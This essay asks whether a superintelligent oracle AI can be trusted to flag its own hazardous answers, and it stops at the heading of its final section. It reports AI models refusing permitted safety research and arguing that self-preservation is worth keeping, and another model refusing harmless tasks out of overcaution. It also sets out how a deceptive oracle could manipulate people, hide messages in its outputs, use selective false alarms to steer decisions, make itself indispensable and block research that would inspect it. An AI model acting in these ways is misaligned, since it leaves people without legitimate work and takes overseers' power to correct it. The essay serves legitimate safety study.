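# Whether a superintelligent oracle can be trusted to flag its own hazardous answers

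## What does it mean for an oracle to flag its own answers?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or control over other machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the web forum that hosted much of the early discussion. Most of that discussion concerns a superintelligent oracle, meaning one far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

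Restricting a superintelligent system to answering questions appeals to people who worry about what it might do if it could act freely. The system might be misaligned, meaning that its goals might differ from what its makers or users intend, and the restriction seems to offer the benefits of its intelligence with less risk. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the main academic paper on the subject, concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Part of the danger comes from the answers, because even a true answer can do harm once people have it.

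One response is to have the oracle use hazard flags, which are its own reports that an answer would be dangerous to release. A superintelligent system might foresee consequences that people cannot, which is a reason to rely on its flags, but doubts about its motives are a reason not to. To weigh these points, it helps to know what a flag would warn of, when it would come, and how it could go wrong.

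### Four ways an answer can be dangerous

In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, asked LessWrong's readers to suggest such questions. One reader asked in what respect the questions should be safe, and separated the risk that people do something stupid with the answer from the risk that the machine consumes the universe in working it out. The second risk is a failure of confinement, because a system that can seize resources can affect the world in ways other than answering, and so is not an oracle in the sense used here. Hazard flags deal with what happens after the answer comes out, which covers several quite different things.

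Bostrom (2011) provides a vocabulary for part of this question. *Information Hazards* defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He excluded false information because many of the ways it causes harm are obvious. His examples range from spoiled football results to blueprints for weapons.

The most obvious danger is an answer that helps someone who means harm. Bostrom's example is a burglar, who does better if he knows where a family keeps its money and when it will be home. A true answer to "When does the family at number 12 get back from holiday?" is innocent if the neighbour who feeds the cat is asking, but its wording doesn't show whether the neighbour or a burglar will use it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), a formal paper that treats the AI as an oracle, considers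 a more awkward version of this problem, in which advice would give an apparent defender enough information to sabotage an attacker, and it is then no longer clear which side the AI should favour.

An answer can also disrupt society even when everyone acts reasonably. Suppose an oracle explains how to read a person's genes for the risk of illness, and privacy law keeps the results from insurers. People who learn that they are at high risk buy more health insurance. Insurers expect this and raise their premiums, which drives away people at low risk, so premiums rise again. In the extreme case, the market collapses. The mechanism is real, although Bostrom, who describes this case, considers so extreme an outcome unrealistic because much of the variation in health has nothing to do with genes.

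The next danger is in how the oracle writes its answer. An oracle with a stake in which camera you buy could describe two cameras using only true sentences, but choose and order them so that you want the one it prefers. Armstrong's shorter paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls this kind of manipulation social engineering and treats it as an oracle's fastest route to power. As evidence it cites games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI shut in a box and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. The gatekeeper would earn $10 for refusing, but Yudkowsky got out in three games of five. We can't learn much from five informal games about how often this would happen, but they do show that argument alone can be enough, even when a human is making it.

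Finally, an oracle's forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a question-answering system that predicts a share price. Anyone who knows the prediction will factor it into their trades, which may make it wrong even if it would have been right had no one heard it. A forecast can also help make itself true. Bostrom points out that people act less honestly when they believe they live in a dishonest society. An oracle that announced a coming rise in corruption might therefore help cause it, and anyone who later checked the forecast would mark it as correct.

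Bostrom's term "information hazard" fits some of these cases better than others. The burglar and the insurance market are information hazards by definition. Manipulation is one only where the content is true and the harm comes from its selection or presentation, and a share forecast may be true or false depending on whether anyone releases it. A hazard flag has to cover all of these cases. To flag the burglar's answer, the oracle must predict what other people will do. To flag a manipulative answer, it must admit to the manipulation, which a system that has just tried to manipulate its reader may well not do.

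### A caveat at the end of the question

A simple way to get an oracle to flag its own answers is to end each question with an instruction not to answer if the knowledge would be very disruptive. The oracle would then have to work out enough of the answer to estimate what would happen if people knew it, and stay silent if the consequences were bad enough. By staying silent, it would be both judging the answer hazardous and deciding that nobody should have it.

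Other safeguards leave more to people and don't rely on the oracle's good faith. One is to publish the questions in advance so that outsiders can object. Another is to put each question to a vote and require a large majority, say nine-tenths, so that any group larger than a tenth of the voters can block it. However, people who vet a question don't have the answer, and the question is a poor guide to it. "Which genes go with which illnesses?" sounds like a public health question, but its answer could cause trouble with insurance several steps later. Publishing a question can also create what Bostrom calls an "attention hazard", the risk that comes from merely pointing people towards a potent idea.

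The caveat leaves the judgement to the oracle, the only party that has the answer. But people outside cannot tell whether a silence was justified, and the oracle could steer them by choosing when to stay silent. The caveat can be combined with public vetting, so that a question is vetted first and still carries the caveat when it reaches the oracle.

Differences in values also matter once an oracle has to decide which answers are harmful or "very disruptive", and this weakens one of the better arguments for building oracles. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a safe oracle is far easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI, because groups with opposed values would all want it to stay in its box and answer accurately. It claims that even the difference between Hitler and Gandhi does not matter for this purpose. But people with different values would disagree about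 which answers the oracle should flag. Information that leads the police to a criminal is a hazard to the criminal, as Bostrom notes, yet most people would want it released. Judging answers by how disruptive they are does not solve the problem, since a convincing case for abolition would have been very disruptive to a slave-owning society.

The threshold is just as hard to set. Bostrom observes that even medical and agricultural advances that save infants' lives carry some risk, because overpopulation can affect conflict and the environment. If almost any useful discovery is a little hazardous, an oracle that flagged every hazard would flag nearly everything. Someone has to decide how much harm is too much, and a questioner who attaches the caveat leaves that decision to the oracle.

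### When the flag comes, and what it contains

The strictest arrangement is for the oracle to flag a question before giving any answer, by refusing. *From Superinelligence* (the spelling is the original's), an anonymous reader's notes on Bostrom's later book about superintelligence, lists an oracle that refuses when it predicts disastrous consequences. But a refusal also reveals information. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, and he mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Sometimes an adversary only needs to know that something can be done. If an oracle refuses to say whether there is a cheap way to pick a certain lock, the refusal suggests that there is, and a questioner could learn more by asking related questions and noting which ones it refuses.

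An oracle can deliver a flag together with the answer, as a warning. This works when the first reader is trustworthy and the harm would come from passing the answer on. For example, a locksmith who learns of a flaw in a common lock can fix it and keep quiet. The flag comes too late if the answer itself manipulates the reader, because by the time anyone acts on the flag, they have read the answer.

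In a third arrangement, the oracle sends its flag to reviewers while the answer stays locked away. If the reviewers may open the answer, they can compare it with the warning. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which somebody can check a flag before the public is exposed. But the reviewers themselves are exposed, and they give a manipulative answer a small and identifiable audience. They also hold considerable power. Bostrom remarks that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and a committee with sole access to the answers a superintelligence flags as too dangerous for everyone else would be an extreme case. Reviewers who see only the flag avoid the exposure, but they know hardly more than a questioner who receives no response.

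The content of the flag matters as much as its timing. With a yes/no flag, the oracle decides how much risk is acceptable. If it instead gives a probability of harm and states which harm, people can decide. They may be willing to release an answer with a one per cent chance of inconveniencing some insurers, but not one with the same chance of starting an epidemic. A reasoned warning also explains who would be hurt and by what steps, so a reader can look for the weak step. This is the most useful kind of flag to a sceptic, but it may reveal the hazardous information itself. For example, a full explanation of why an answer would help burglars gives away a good part of that answer.

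Longer flags also give an oracle more opportunity to manipulate people or pass hidden messages. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends narrowing an oracle's output, if possible to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", because social engineering then takes much longer. It counts even the first three significant figures of a probability as an added risk, since more possible answers mean more chances to pass a hidden message. A yes/no flag carries at most one bit, a probability to three decimal places about ten, and a paragraph of prose can carry hundreds. People who want reasons they can check must therefore accept that the oracle can also use its explanation to persuade them.

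### Four ways a flag can fail

An oracle can under-report, leaving a hazardous answer unflagged, or over-report, flagging an answer that is not hazardous. Under-reporting is more alarming, but over-reporting also does harm. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to ignore it, since the benefits of information may be so large that people invest too little in it even after accounting for the hazards. A false alarm over a medical answer can lead to deaths, and the mistake will go unnoticed if nobody reads the answer.

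Either failure can happen by mistake or on purpose, so it helps to distinguish an oracle's accuracy, meaning whether its beliefs are true, from its honesty, meaning whether it says what it believes. An honest oracle will still misreport hazards if it is wrong about the world or about what people care about. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, makes the point about people's values for a related kind of AI, one that carries out commands and describes the expected result beforehand. The future is large and the description has to be short, so the AI must pick out the details that people would object to. If it is wrong about their values and does not know where, it will leave those details out. A well-meaning oracle can fail to flag hazards for the same reason.

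When an oracle fails to flag a hazardous answer or flags a safe one, an outside observer can't tell from the flag alone whether the oracle made an honest mistake or lied. As oracles gain knowledge, honest mistakes should become rarer, but deliberate misreporting by a misaligned oracle would become harder to catch.

| | By honest error | By intent |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting: a hazardous answer goes out without a flag | The oracle does not foresee that gene tests will upset the insurance market, or does not realise that people would mind | The oracle foresees the harm and omits the flag, because release serves its own goals |
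| Over-reporting: a harmless answer gets a flag | The oracle overrates the chance that burglars will profit from an answer about door locks, and locksmiths never see it | The oracle knows that the answer is harmless and flags it anyway, because it gains if people do without the answer or believe in the danger |

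## Would an oracle foresee harm better than people do?

Assuming for now that the oracle is honest, whether to rely on its flags depends on how much it knows and how far ahead it can predict consequences. To recognise a dangerous answer, someone has to understand it, think of the people who might use it and work out what they would do. Human reviewers usually manage only part of this. A chemist, for example, can follow an answer about chemistry but may know little about smuggling. A superintelligent oracle would know both subjects and could consider thousands of possible uses in the time a committee takes to discuss one.

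People miss hazards that someone with the right knowledge could have spotted. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a map of the routes its users ran and cycled. The map named nobody and looked like harmless publicity. Two months later a student noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, because soldiers wore fitness trackers while jogging. The inference was simple, but someone had to realize that the app's users included soldiers. An oracle that considered what every sort of reader could learn from each answer would probably have realized this.

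The argument for relying on the oracle gets stronger as its answers get harder to understand. Strava's staff could have understood their own map, but a superintelligent oracle may give answers that no reviewer can follow. Nobody can trace the consequences of an answer they don't understand, so the oracle may be the only one able to foresee the harm.

### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

No superintelligent oracle exists, but people can already score AI systems' forecasts. The usual comparison is with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away.

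ForecastBench tests forecasting skill, with some questions drawn from databases of figures such as share prices and others from prediction markets. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the database questions in May. By July, a system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often concern one-off events with fewer past figures to look up. Across the whole benchmark, the institute found no statistically significant difference between Cassi's accuracy and the superforecasters' (p = 0.41).

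The comparison is weakest on the human side. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a single set of past forecasts is no substitute for competing against people who are still forecasting. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

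Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by having people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each of 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and could read one another's comments. The ten bots were chosen for their performance on a separate set of questions and could not see the professionals' predictions.

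Metaculus scores the bots on each question by dividing the probability they gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by 100. If the professionals gave 80% to something that happened and the bots gave 72%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.9), or about −10.5. A score of zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average scores since 2024, and the last column below converts each back into a ratio.

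| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% below the professionals' |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% below |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% below |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% below |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% below |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% below |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

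On 5 September 2026 an AI bot also won an open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, ahead of hundreds of entrants. Other bots came second and fifth. The win is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the questions reach only four months ahead and, as Hindustan Times points out, the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such wins "more like exhibition results".

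On short-range questions, the best AI systems are about as good as the best people, and nobody has shown that they are better. Telling the Future attributes their success to speed and breadth: an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week, and for one question an agent read election results in Amharic. The same strengths would help an oracle recognize that a map of joggers could also reveal where soldiers are.

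### The prediction that a flag needs

Most forecasting contest questions are about whether something will happen. To flag a hazardous answer, an oracle has to compare two futures, one in which people get the answer and one in which they don't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail top superforecasters on these questions.

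Even a good conditional forecast can mislead by picking up a pattern that has nothing to do with the release. Bad news about a bank tends to come out when the bank is already in trouble, so customers often rush to withdraw their money after such news even when the news made no difference. An oracle that had learned only this pattern would overstate the harm of releasing the news. One remedy is to forecast every combination of the other relevant facts and compare cases that differ only in the release. Ten yes/no facts make 1,024 combinations, which a machine can handle easily but a human panel can't. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. Testing it is difficult because researchers can't rerun history, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

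In each of the two futures, the oracle has to predict both what the answer makes possible and what people will do about it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that required both. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave 7%, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and fifty years of work on vaccines have failed. It also expected that few people would keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness.

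A superintelligent oracle would probably improve on human foresight most in biology. Its advantage in predicting what people will do is less certain. AI forecasters do well partly because they can look up how often similar things have happened before, but the most dangerous answers may have no precedent. If nobody has ever had a cheap way to open every lock, there is no record of what people do with one.

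### Which outcomes count as harm

Even if the oracle gets all these predictions right, it still has to judge whether the result is harmful, which is a question of values.

An oracle needs to understand human concepts even if it never flags anything. *Thinking inside the box* points out that an oracle's answers have to be informative as well as accurate, which already requires it to grasp concepts as people use them. If someone asks what will happen when a city dams a river, "water will collect behind the dam" is accurate but useless. An informative answer mentions the electricity and the village that will be flooded. To choose these details, an oracle must already know a good deal about what people care about.

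To be useful, an oracle has to know what people care about, but it can't judge harm from that knowledge alone. It also has to weigh one person's concerns against another's. It may know that villagers will call a dam a disaster and that the city will call it progress, and it may predict the vote in each place to within a few people. Whether it should flag an answer explaining how to build the dam still depends on how much the village's concerns should count against the city's.

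People could turn this judgement into a prediction by asking the oracle, "If these twelve people spent a month studying the answer, would most of them vote to release it?" That question has a definite answer, and people could check the oracle's predictions on harmless topics by convening the panel. The value judgement would then lie in choosing the twelve people and the voting rule. This is an improvement because people would make that choice openly and before they knew which answers the oracle would hold back.

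### When the warning changes the outcome

A flag can change what people do, just as a share-price forecast can. Suppose a town bank has made bad loans but will recover in two years if its customers don't withdraw their money. Someone asks the oracle whether the bank is sound. The oracle predicts that the answer would cause a panic if it came out, so it flags the answer. If customers hear about the flag, they may infer that the bank is in trouble and withdraw their money.

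Suppose the oracle has to announce the chance of a run on a bank. If it announces zero, the real chance is 10%, and every ten points it adds to the forecast frighten enough customers to add five points to the real chance. Announcing 10% makes the real chance 15%, and correcting the forecast to 15% makes it 17.5%. Repeated corrections bring the forecast closer to 20%, where the real chance is also 20%. This is a fixed point, a forecast that is still true after people have reacted to it. In symbols, if *p* is the announced chance and *f(p)* = 0.1 + 0.5*p* is the real chance that results, the fixed point is where *f(p) = p*, which gives *p* = 0.2.

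*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictive models that alter the data they predict. For example, a lender may charge a borrower more interest because it thinks he may default, which makes him more likely to default. The paper calls a model stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. It proves that repeated retraining leads to a stable model as long as people's reactions are weak enough relative to the shape of the penalty for errors. For the town bank, with squared errors as the penalty, this means each extra point in the forecast must move the real chance by less than a point. Each extra point moves the real chance by half a point, so the corrections die out.

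A forecast that stays accurate once announced can still cause harm. The oracle's 20% forecast of a bank run is accurate, but the chance would have been only 10% if the oracle had announced zero.

Stronger reactions can produce several fixed points. Suppose the customers ignore any forecast below 50%, which leaves the chance of a run at 4%, but rush to the bank at any higher figure, which raises it to 99%. The oracle can then truthfully announce either 4% or 99%. If its makers score it by squared error, its expected penalty is 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038, for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for the alarming one. An oracle that chose the forecast with the lower expected penalty would therefore announce 99% and very probably ruin the bank.

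Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about this problem. A company builds a machine to predict anything and trains it only to reduce its errors. The characters come to worry that it will favour self-fulfilling prophecies, though nobody designed it to. Whether a real system would do so depends on how its makers train it. AI forecasts may already be influencing what they predict. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says that they are probably already having "a small impact" on markets, because customers trade on them.

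There may also be no fixed point. Suppose the central bank lends the town bank cash whenever the oracle announces a chance of a run of 50% or more, which cuts the real chance to 10%, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 80%. Any single number the oracle announces will then be wrong. It can still be honest by saying that the chance is 80% if the central bank hears no warning and 10% if it does. This is the best kind of warning, but anyone who remembers only that the oracle warned of a run and none came will count it as a false alarm.

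Counterfactual oracles forecast a world where nobody reads the forecast, so the forecast can't affect the outcome it predicts. This method doesn't work for flagging hazardous answers, because a flag has to predict what happens when people do read the answer.

### Hazards that better foresight would catch

An honest oracle's foresight should be most useful when an answer makes something technically possible and few people have the expertise to notice. It should also help when the harm follows from a known mechanism, as with the spiral that the gene tests could cause in the insurance market. Reviewers can describe that spiral without an oracle, but they can't easily predict how far it will go.

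An oracle should flag the risk of malicious use more reliably for answers released to the public than for private replies. It may have no way of telling whether a person who asks when a particular family will be on holiday is a burglar. But if one reader in 10,000 is a burglar, an answer published to a million readers reaches about a hundred burglars, and the oracle can estimate what a hundred burglars will do much better than what one stranger will do.

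Nobody has had time to test AI forecasts of hazards that take decades to appear, and more intelligence may not help much if small accidents decide the outcome. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and parts of human affairs may be chaotic too. If so, an honest oracle would give a wide range of possible outcomes, which a yes/no flag cannot express.

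## What could an oracle gain by hiding hazards or raising false alarms?

An oracle that foresees harm better than people do can also foresee which warnings would work against its goals. If it is misaligned, it might use that foresight to misreport, hiding a hazard to get an answer released or inventing one to keep an answer withheld.

### Reasons to leave a hazard unflagged

The simplest motive for hiding a hazard is that the oracle wants something the dangerous answer would bring about, which need not be sinister. Suppose its makers score it on how accurately it forecasts wheat prices, and a government asks it how to steady the supply of bread. The oracle works out that selling all the country's grain stores to one company would do it. It also sees that the company could then starve any province that fell out with it, a hazard it ought to flag. But a market with one seller is easy to forecast,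 so the oracle's scores will rise for years if the government takes the advice. A flag would probably put the government off, so the oracle leaves it out.

The online essay *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes this worry in general terms. An oracle scored on accuracy has a reason to use its answers to make the world more predictable, which can be dangerous even when no single forecast is self-fulfilling. The wheat story depends on the oracle caring about its scores on later questions. An oracle that cared only about the current question would gain nothing from a calmer market next year, and some proposed designs aim to build such an oracle.

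In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expect most oracles to be motivated to gain more control over the world by manipulating users through their answers. The usual reason is that control helps with almost any goal. An oracle that wants control may even create the hazard itself. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives the example of an oracle offering people brilliant technology with a flaw they can't detect. To flag the hazard, the oracle would have to reveal a flaw it had planted.

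Flagging a hazard can also work against the oracle's interests when it has no stake in the answer itself. Suppose that last year it gave farmers a recipe for cheap fertiliser, and it has since worked out that the fertiliser explodes if stored damp. A farmer now asks how to build a shed for it. A flag would protect the farmer, but it would also reveal to the oracle's makers that it missed a serious hazard last year. They might retrain it or switch it off, and an oracle with plans for the future has a reason to avoid both. If its makers investigate it after every flag, they give it a reason to flag less often.

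Training can also make an oracle that has no plans stay silent about hazards. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, where people rate the answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle trained this way will learn which responses bring rewards and will build a detailed model of the people who give them.

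Suppose raters give a useful answer 8 out of 10, but only 6 if it comes with a warning about a danger they can't see, because the warning seems fussy. They give a recipe for poison 2 without a warning and 7 with one. An oracle trained on these scores will learn to flag the hazards raters can see and keep quiet about the others, even though the hazards people can't see are the reason for asking it to flag its answers.

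Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells an example of this fault in a much simpler system. An agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. An oracle doesn't need to block anyone's view if its raters already can't see the hazards.

### Why the writer is a poor judge

Rechecking an answer often catches honest mistakes, and an oracle could do so thousands of times. This doesn't help when the oracle intended the harm, because whatever led it to write the answer also leads it to leave out the flag. Similarly, an accountant who audits the books of a firm he steals from may correct every arithmetic error but won't report the theft.

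Suppose ten of an oracle's answers are hazardous by accident and ten because it wants the harm. An independent reviewer who spots nine hazards in ten would miss two of the twenty. If the oracle reviewed the answers itself with the same skill, it would miss eleven, one by accident and the ten deliberate ones on purpose. Greater skill could only help it catch the accidental one. A second copy of the oracle would probably do no better as a reviewer, since it would have the same goals.

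### Steering by what it holds back

An oracle can also gain by raising false alarms. *Thinking inside the box* notes that even an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could steer human development by answering "undetermined" often enough. Hazard flags would give it the same power and a better excuse for withholding answers, because people expect a responsible oracle to hold some back.

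Suppose a country asks an oracle to work out detailed plans for twenty rival power stations, all of them safe. The oracle prefers number 14, perhaps because it would stand next to the oracle's own computers. If it recommended number 14, people would ask why. Instead it flags the other nineteen as too dangerous to release. The country builds number 14 and thinks it made the choice itself.

Information theory measures the oracle's choices in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one design from twenty takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Choosing whether to flag each of a hundred answers gives the oracle about 10³⁰ possible patterns, or up to a hundred bits. People would grow suspicious if it flagged half of its answers, but a lower rate still leaves many possible patterns. If it flags exactly five of the hundred, it can choose them in about 75 million ways,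 which is about 26 bits.

Bits measure how finely the oracle can choose, but not how much the choice matters. A hundred flags on crossword clues would change nothing, while one flag on a cheap vaccine could lead to thousands of deaths. The people asking also limit the choice, since the oracle in the example could pick only from the twenty designs they sent it.

An oracle can steer people in this way without lying. Almost any useful discovery carries some risk, so each of the nineteen designs probably has a real danger. The oracle could describe all of these dangers accurately and leave out the equal danger in number 14. A reviewer who checked every flag would find them all true.

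### Becoming indispensable and avoiding inspection

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle might become so important to society that people dare not turn it off, whatever it does. False alarms would help it become that important. A false storm warning is exposed when the storm doesn't come, but an oracle's false alarm would go undetected if the flagged answer stayed locked away. Each false alarm would look like a disaster averted. After a few hundred, a government that wanted to turn the oracle off would have to consider who would spot the next disaster. The oracle would have to ration its alarms, though, since people would stop consulting one that flagged everything.

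An oracle might also flag answers that would help people examine it. Suppose researchers ask how to tell, from the inner workings of an AI system, whether it believes what it is saying. The oracle could warn that criminals would use the method to remove the safeguards from other systems. The warning might be true, but withholding the answer would leave the researchers with no better way to examine the oracle.

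Some current models refuse to help with research of this kind, though probably not out of self-interest. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK's AI Security Institute to see whether they would sabotage safety research while playing research assistants inside an AI company. The researchers found no sabotage, although they could not rule out a model that sabotages research only when it is sure that nobody will catch it. But two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help. When the research aimed to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself, for example, they sometimes replied that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and worth keeping.

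In some scenarios the research would alter the model helping with it, and in others it would alter a different model. If the models were protecting themselves, they should have refused more often when the research would alter them, but their overall refusal rates were about the same. This is good evidence against self-interest, though not conclusive, since a model might see the other model as its replacement. The two models also refused openly and gave their reasons, even unflattering ones, whereas an oracle with something to hide would give a more respectable excuse.

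### Warnings with and without reasons

People could try to catch false alarms by asking the oracle to explain its flags, but if it gives no explanation, they have very little to check. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had this difficulty with Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They asked models to choose between a sure payoff and a fifty-fifty gamble, and Opus 5.5 refused so often that they left it out of their main analysis. In one version, where the payoff was a number of tokens for the model itself, with no use outside the game, it refused every time. The refusals came as a code from a safety filter, with no reason attached, and the researchers could not establish the cause. The researchers knew that their questions were harmless, but people who received an unexplained flag on a locked answer would not know whether their question was.

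Explanations bring the opposite problem, because they can reveal the hazard. The oracle could explain only the general idea. That would deal with what Bostrom calls a data hazard, in which the danger lies in specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It would not deal with an idea hazard, in which the general idea is itself dangerous. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, which might be all that a well-prepared developer needed.

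The oracle could be even vaguer and name only the field in which the danger lies. That would still be an attention hazard, because a hint that helps a reviewer find the danger would also shorten the search for an attacker who saw it. If there are a thousand ways to attack a city's water supply and a flag narrows them to ten, the attacker can skip 99% of the search.

A dishonest oracle can exploit this dilemma. When people ask why it flagged an answer, it can reply that the reasons are too dangerous to give, as an honest oracle sometimes would. That reply is a second hazard flag, on the explanation instead of the answer, and people can't check it any better than the first. The oracle can abuse partial explanations in the same way. If it lists seven steps leading from an answer to an epidemic but withholds step four as too dangerous to describe, reviewers can confirm the other six and still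 not know whether the alarm is false, because one broken step would make it false.

### What the argument has to assume

An oracle that could gain by misreporting hazards would not necessarily do so, and sceptics can fairly reply that the argument assumes the motives it needs. Thorstad makes this reply to a related argument, that AI systems will seek power over humanity because power is useful for so many goals. He separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, an oracle might see that a false alarm would serve its goals but not raise one, because it also values honesty.

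An oracle would deliberately misreport hazards only if it had a goal that its flags could affect, cared about that goal more than about honesty and the risk of discovery, and noticed that a false report would help. A superintelligent oracle would almost certainly notice, but we can't infer what it would care about from its intelligence.

Thorstad's objection has less force against the concern about false flags than against the argument he was answering, because an AI would have to care remarkably little about people to disempower humanity but would need only a slight bias to distort its hazard flags. His own example of slight misalignment is a system that values people's drinking green tea a little too much. He is right that nobody need fear a catastrophe from such a system, but an oracle with this bias might well flag a study favorable to coffee if the decision were close. A small bias like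 this would do damage mainly in close cases, but there would be many of them if nearly every useful answer carries some risk.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality too well to misread their instructions as crudely as the machines in older thought experiments, such as a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. The exchange is decent evidence that the model knows what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, because it is the model's own report of what it would do, and trusting an oracle's hazard flags also depends on whether such reports can be believed.

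Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to examine the claim that they will, and finds some truth in it. He doubts that it predicts much, since without knowing an agent's final goals one can't always tell which of its options would give it more power. Similarly, someone who doesn't know what an oracle wants can't tell which answers it might misreport, and so can't correct for the bias by discounting its flags on certain topics. Tarsney adds that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A superintelligent oracle that every government consulted might be such an agent.

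Training could teach an oracle to under-report hazards if raters mark down warnings they can't understand and the oracle learns to please them. Of the possible motives, this one requires the fewest assumptions, because the oracle needs no long-term goals or wish for power. It is also the motive for under-reporting that ordinary developers are most likely to create by accident.

### False alarms from an honest oracle

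False alarms don't need a motive either, because an honest oracle may be too cautious. Its makers may even have asked for this. Suppose they deduct 100 points for each hazard it misses and one point for each false alarm. The oracle then does best by flagging any answer with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being hazardous. If it gives a hundred answers that each have a 2% chance of being hazardous, it will flag all of them, and about 98 of the flags will be false alarms. The oracle has not misled anyone who knows the penalties, but a yes/no flag doesn't distinguish these answers from ones it is sure are hazardous.

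Today's models also raise false alarms for cruder reasons. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) describes research by Röttger and colleagues on "exaggerated safety", in which a model refuses a harmless request because of its surface wording. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question contains the word "kill".

Opus 5.5's refusals show how easily this kind of mistake can look like self-interest. The model refused most often when a decision concerned itself, and in the more realistic scenarios it refused 70% of the time when the subject was AI, compared with 33% for subjects such as medicine and farming. But in a scenario about the model's autonomy, Mikaelson and colleagues found that it refused 89% of the time if the gamble came first and 1% if the sure option did, although the order doesn't change what the model stands to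 gain or lose. Opus 5.5 also refused up to a third of the time on some questions that contained only bare numbers. The researchers suspect that it was reacting to wording. Two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, never refused in about 36,000 calls on the same prompts.

Models sometimes drop excessive caution when they reconsider or hear a good reason. Souly and colleagues saw the pre-release Opus 4.5 start to refuse a task, decide that it was overthinking the implications, and carry on. Outside the formal tests, one of their researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use when they were being tested. It refused until the researcher explained in writing why the research mattered, while Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation. If an oracle drops a flag when given a good reason, the flag was probably honest, though a dishonest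 oracle could also drop the flags it cared least about.

Rewording a question is an easy way to find false alarms caused by its phrasing, and it would work on an oracle as sensitive to phrasing as today's models. A superintelligent oracle that raised false alarms on purpose would recognise both versions as the same question and flag them both. It would then look more reliable on this test than an honest but over-cautious oracle.

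## Could an oracle be built with no motive to misreport?

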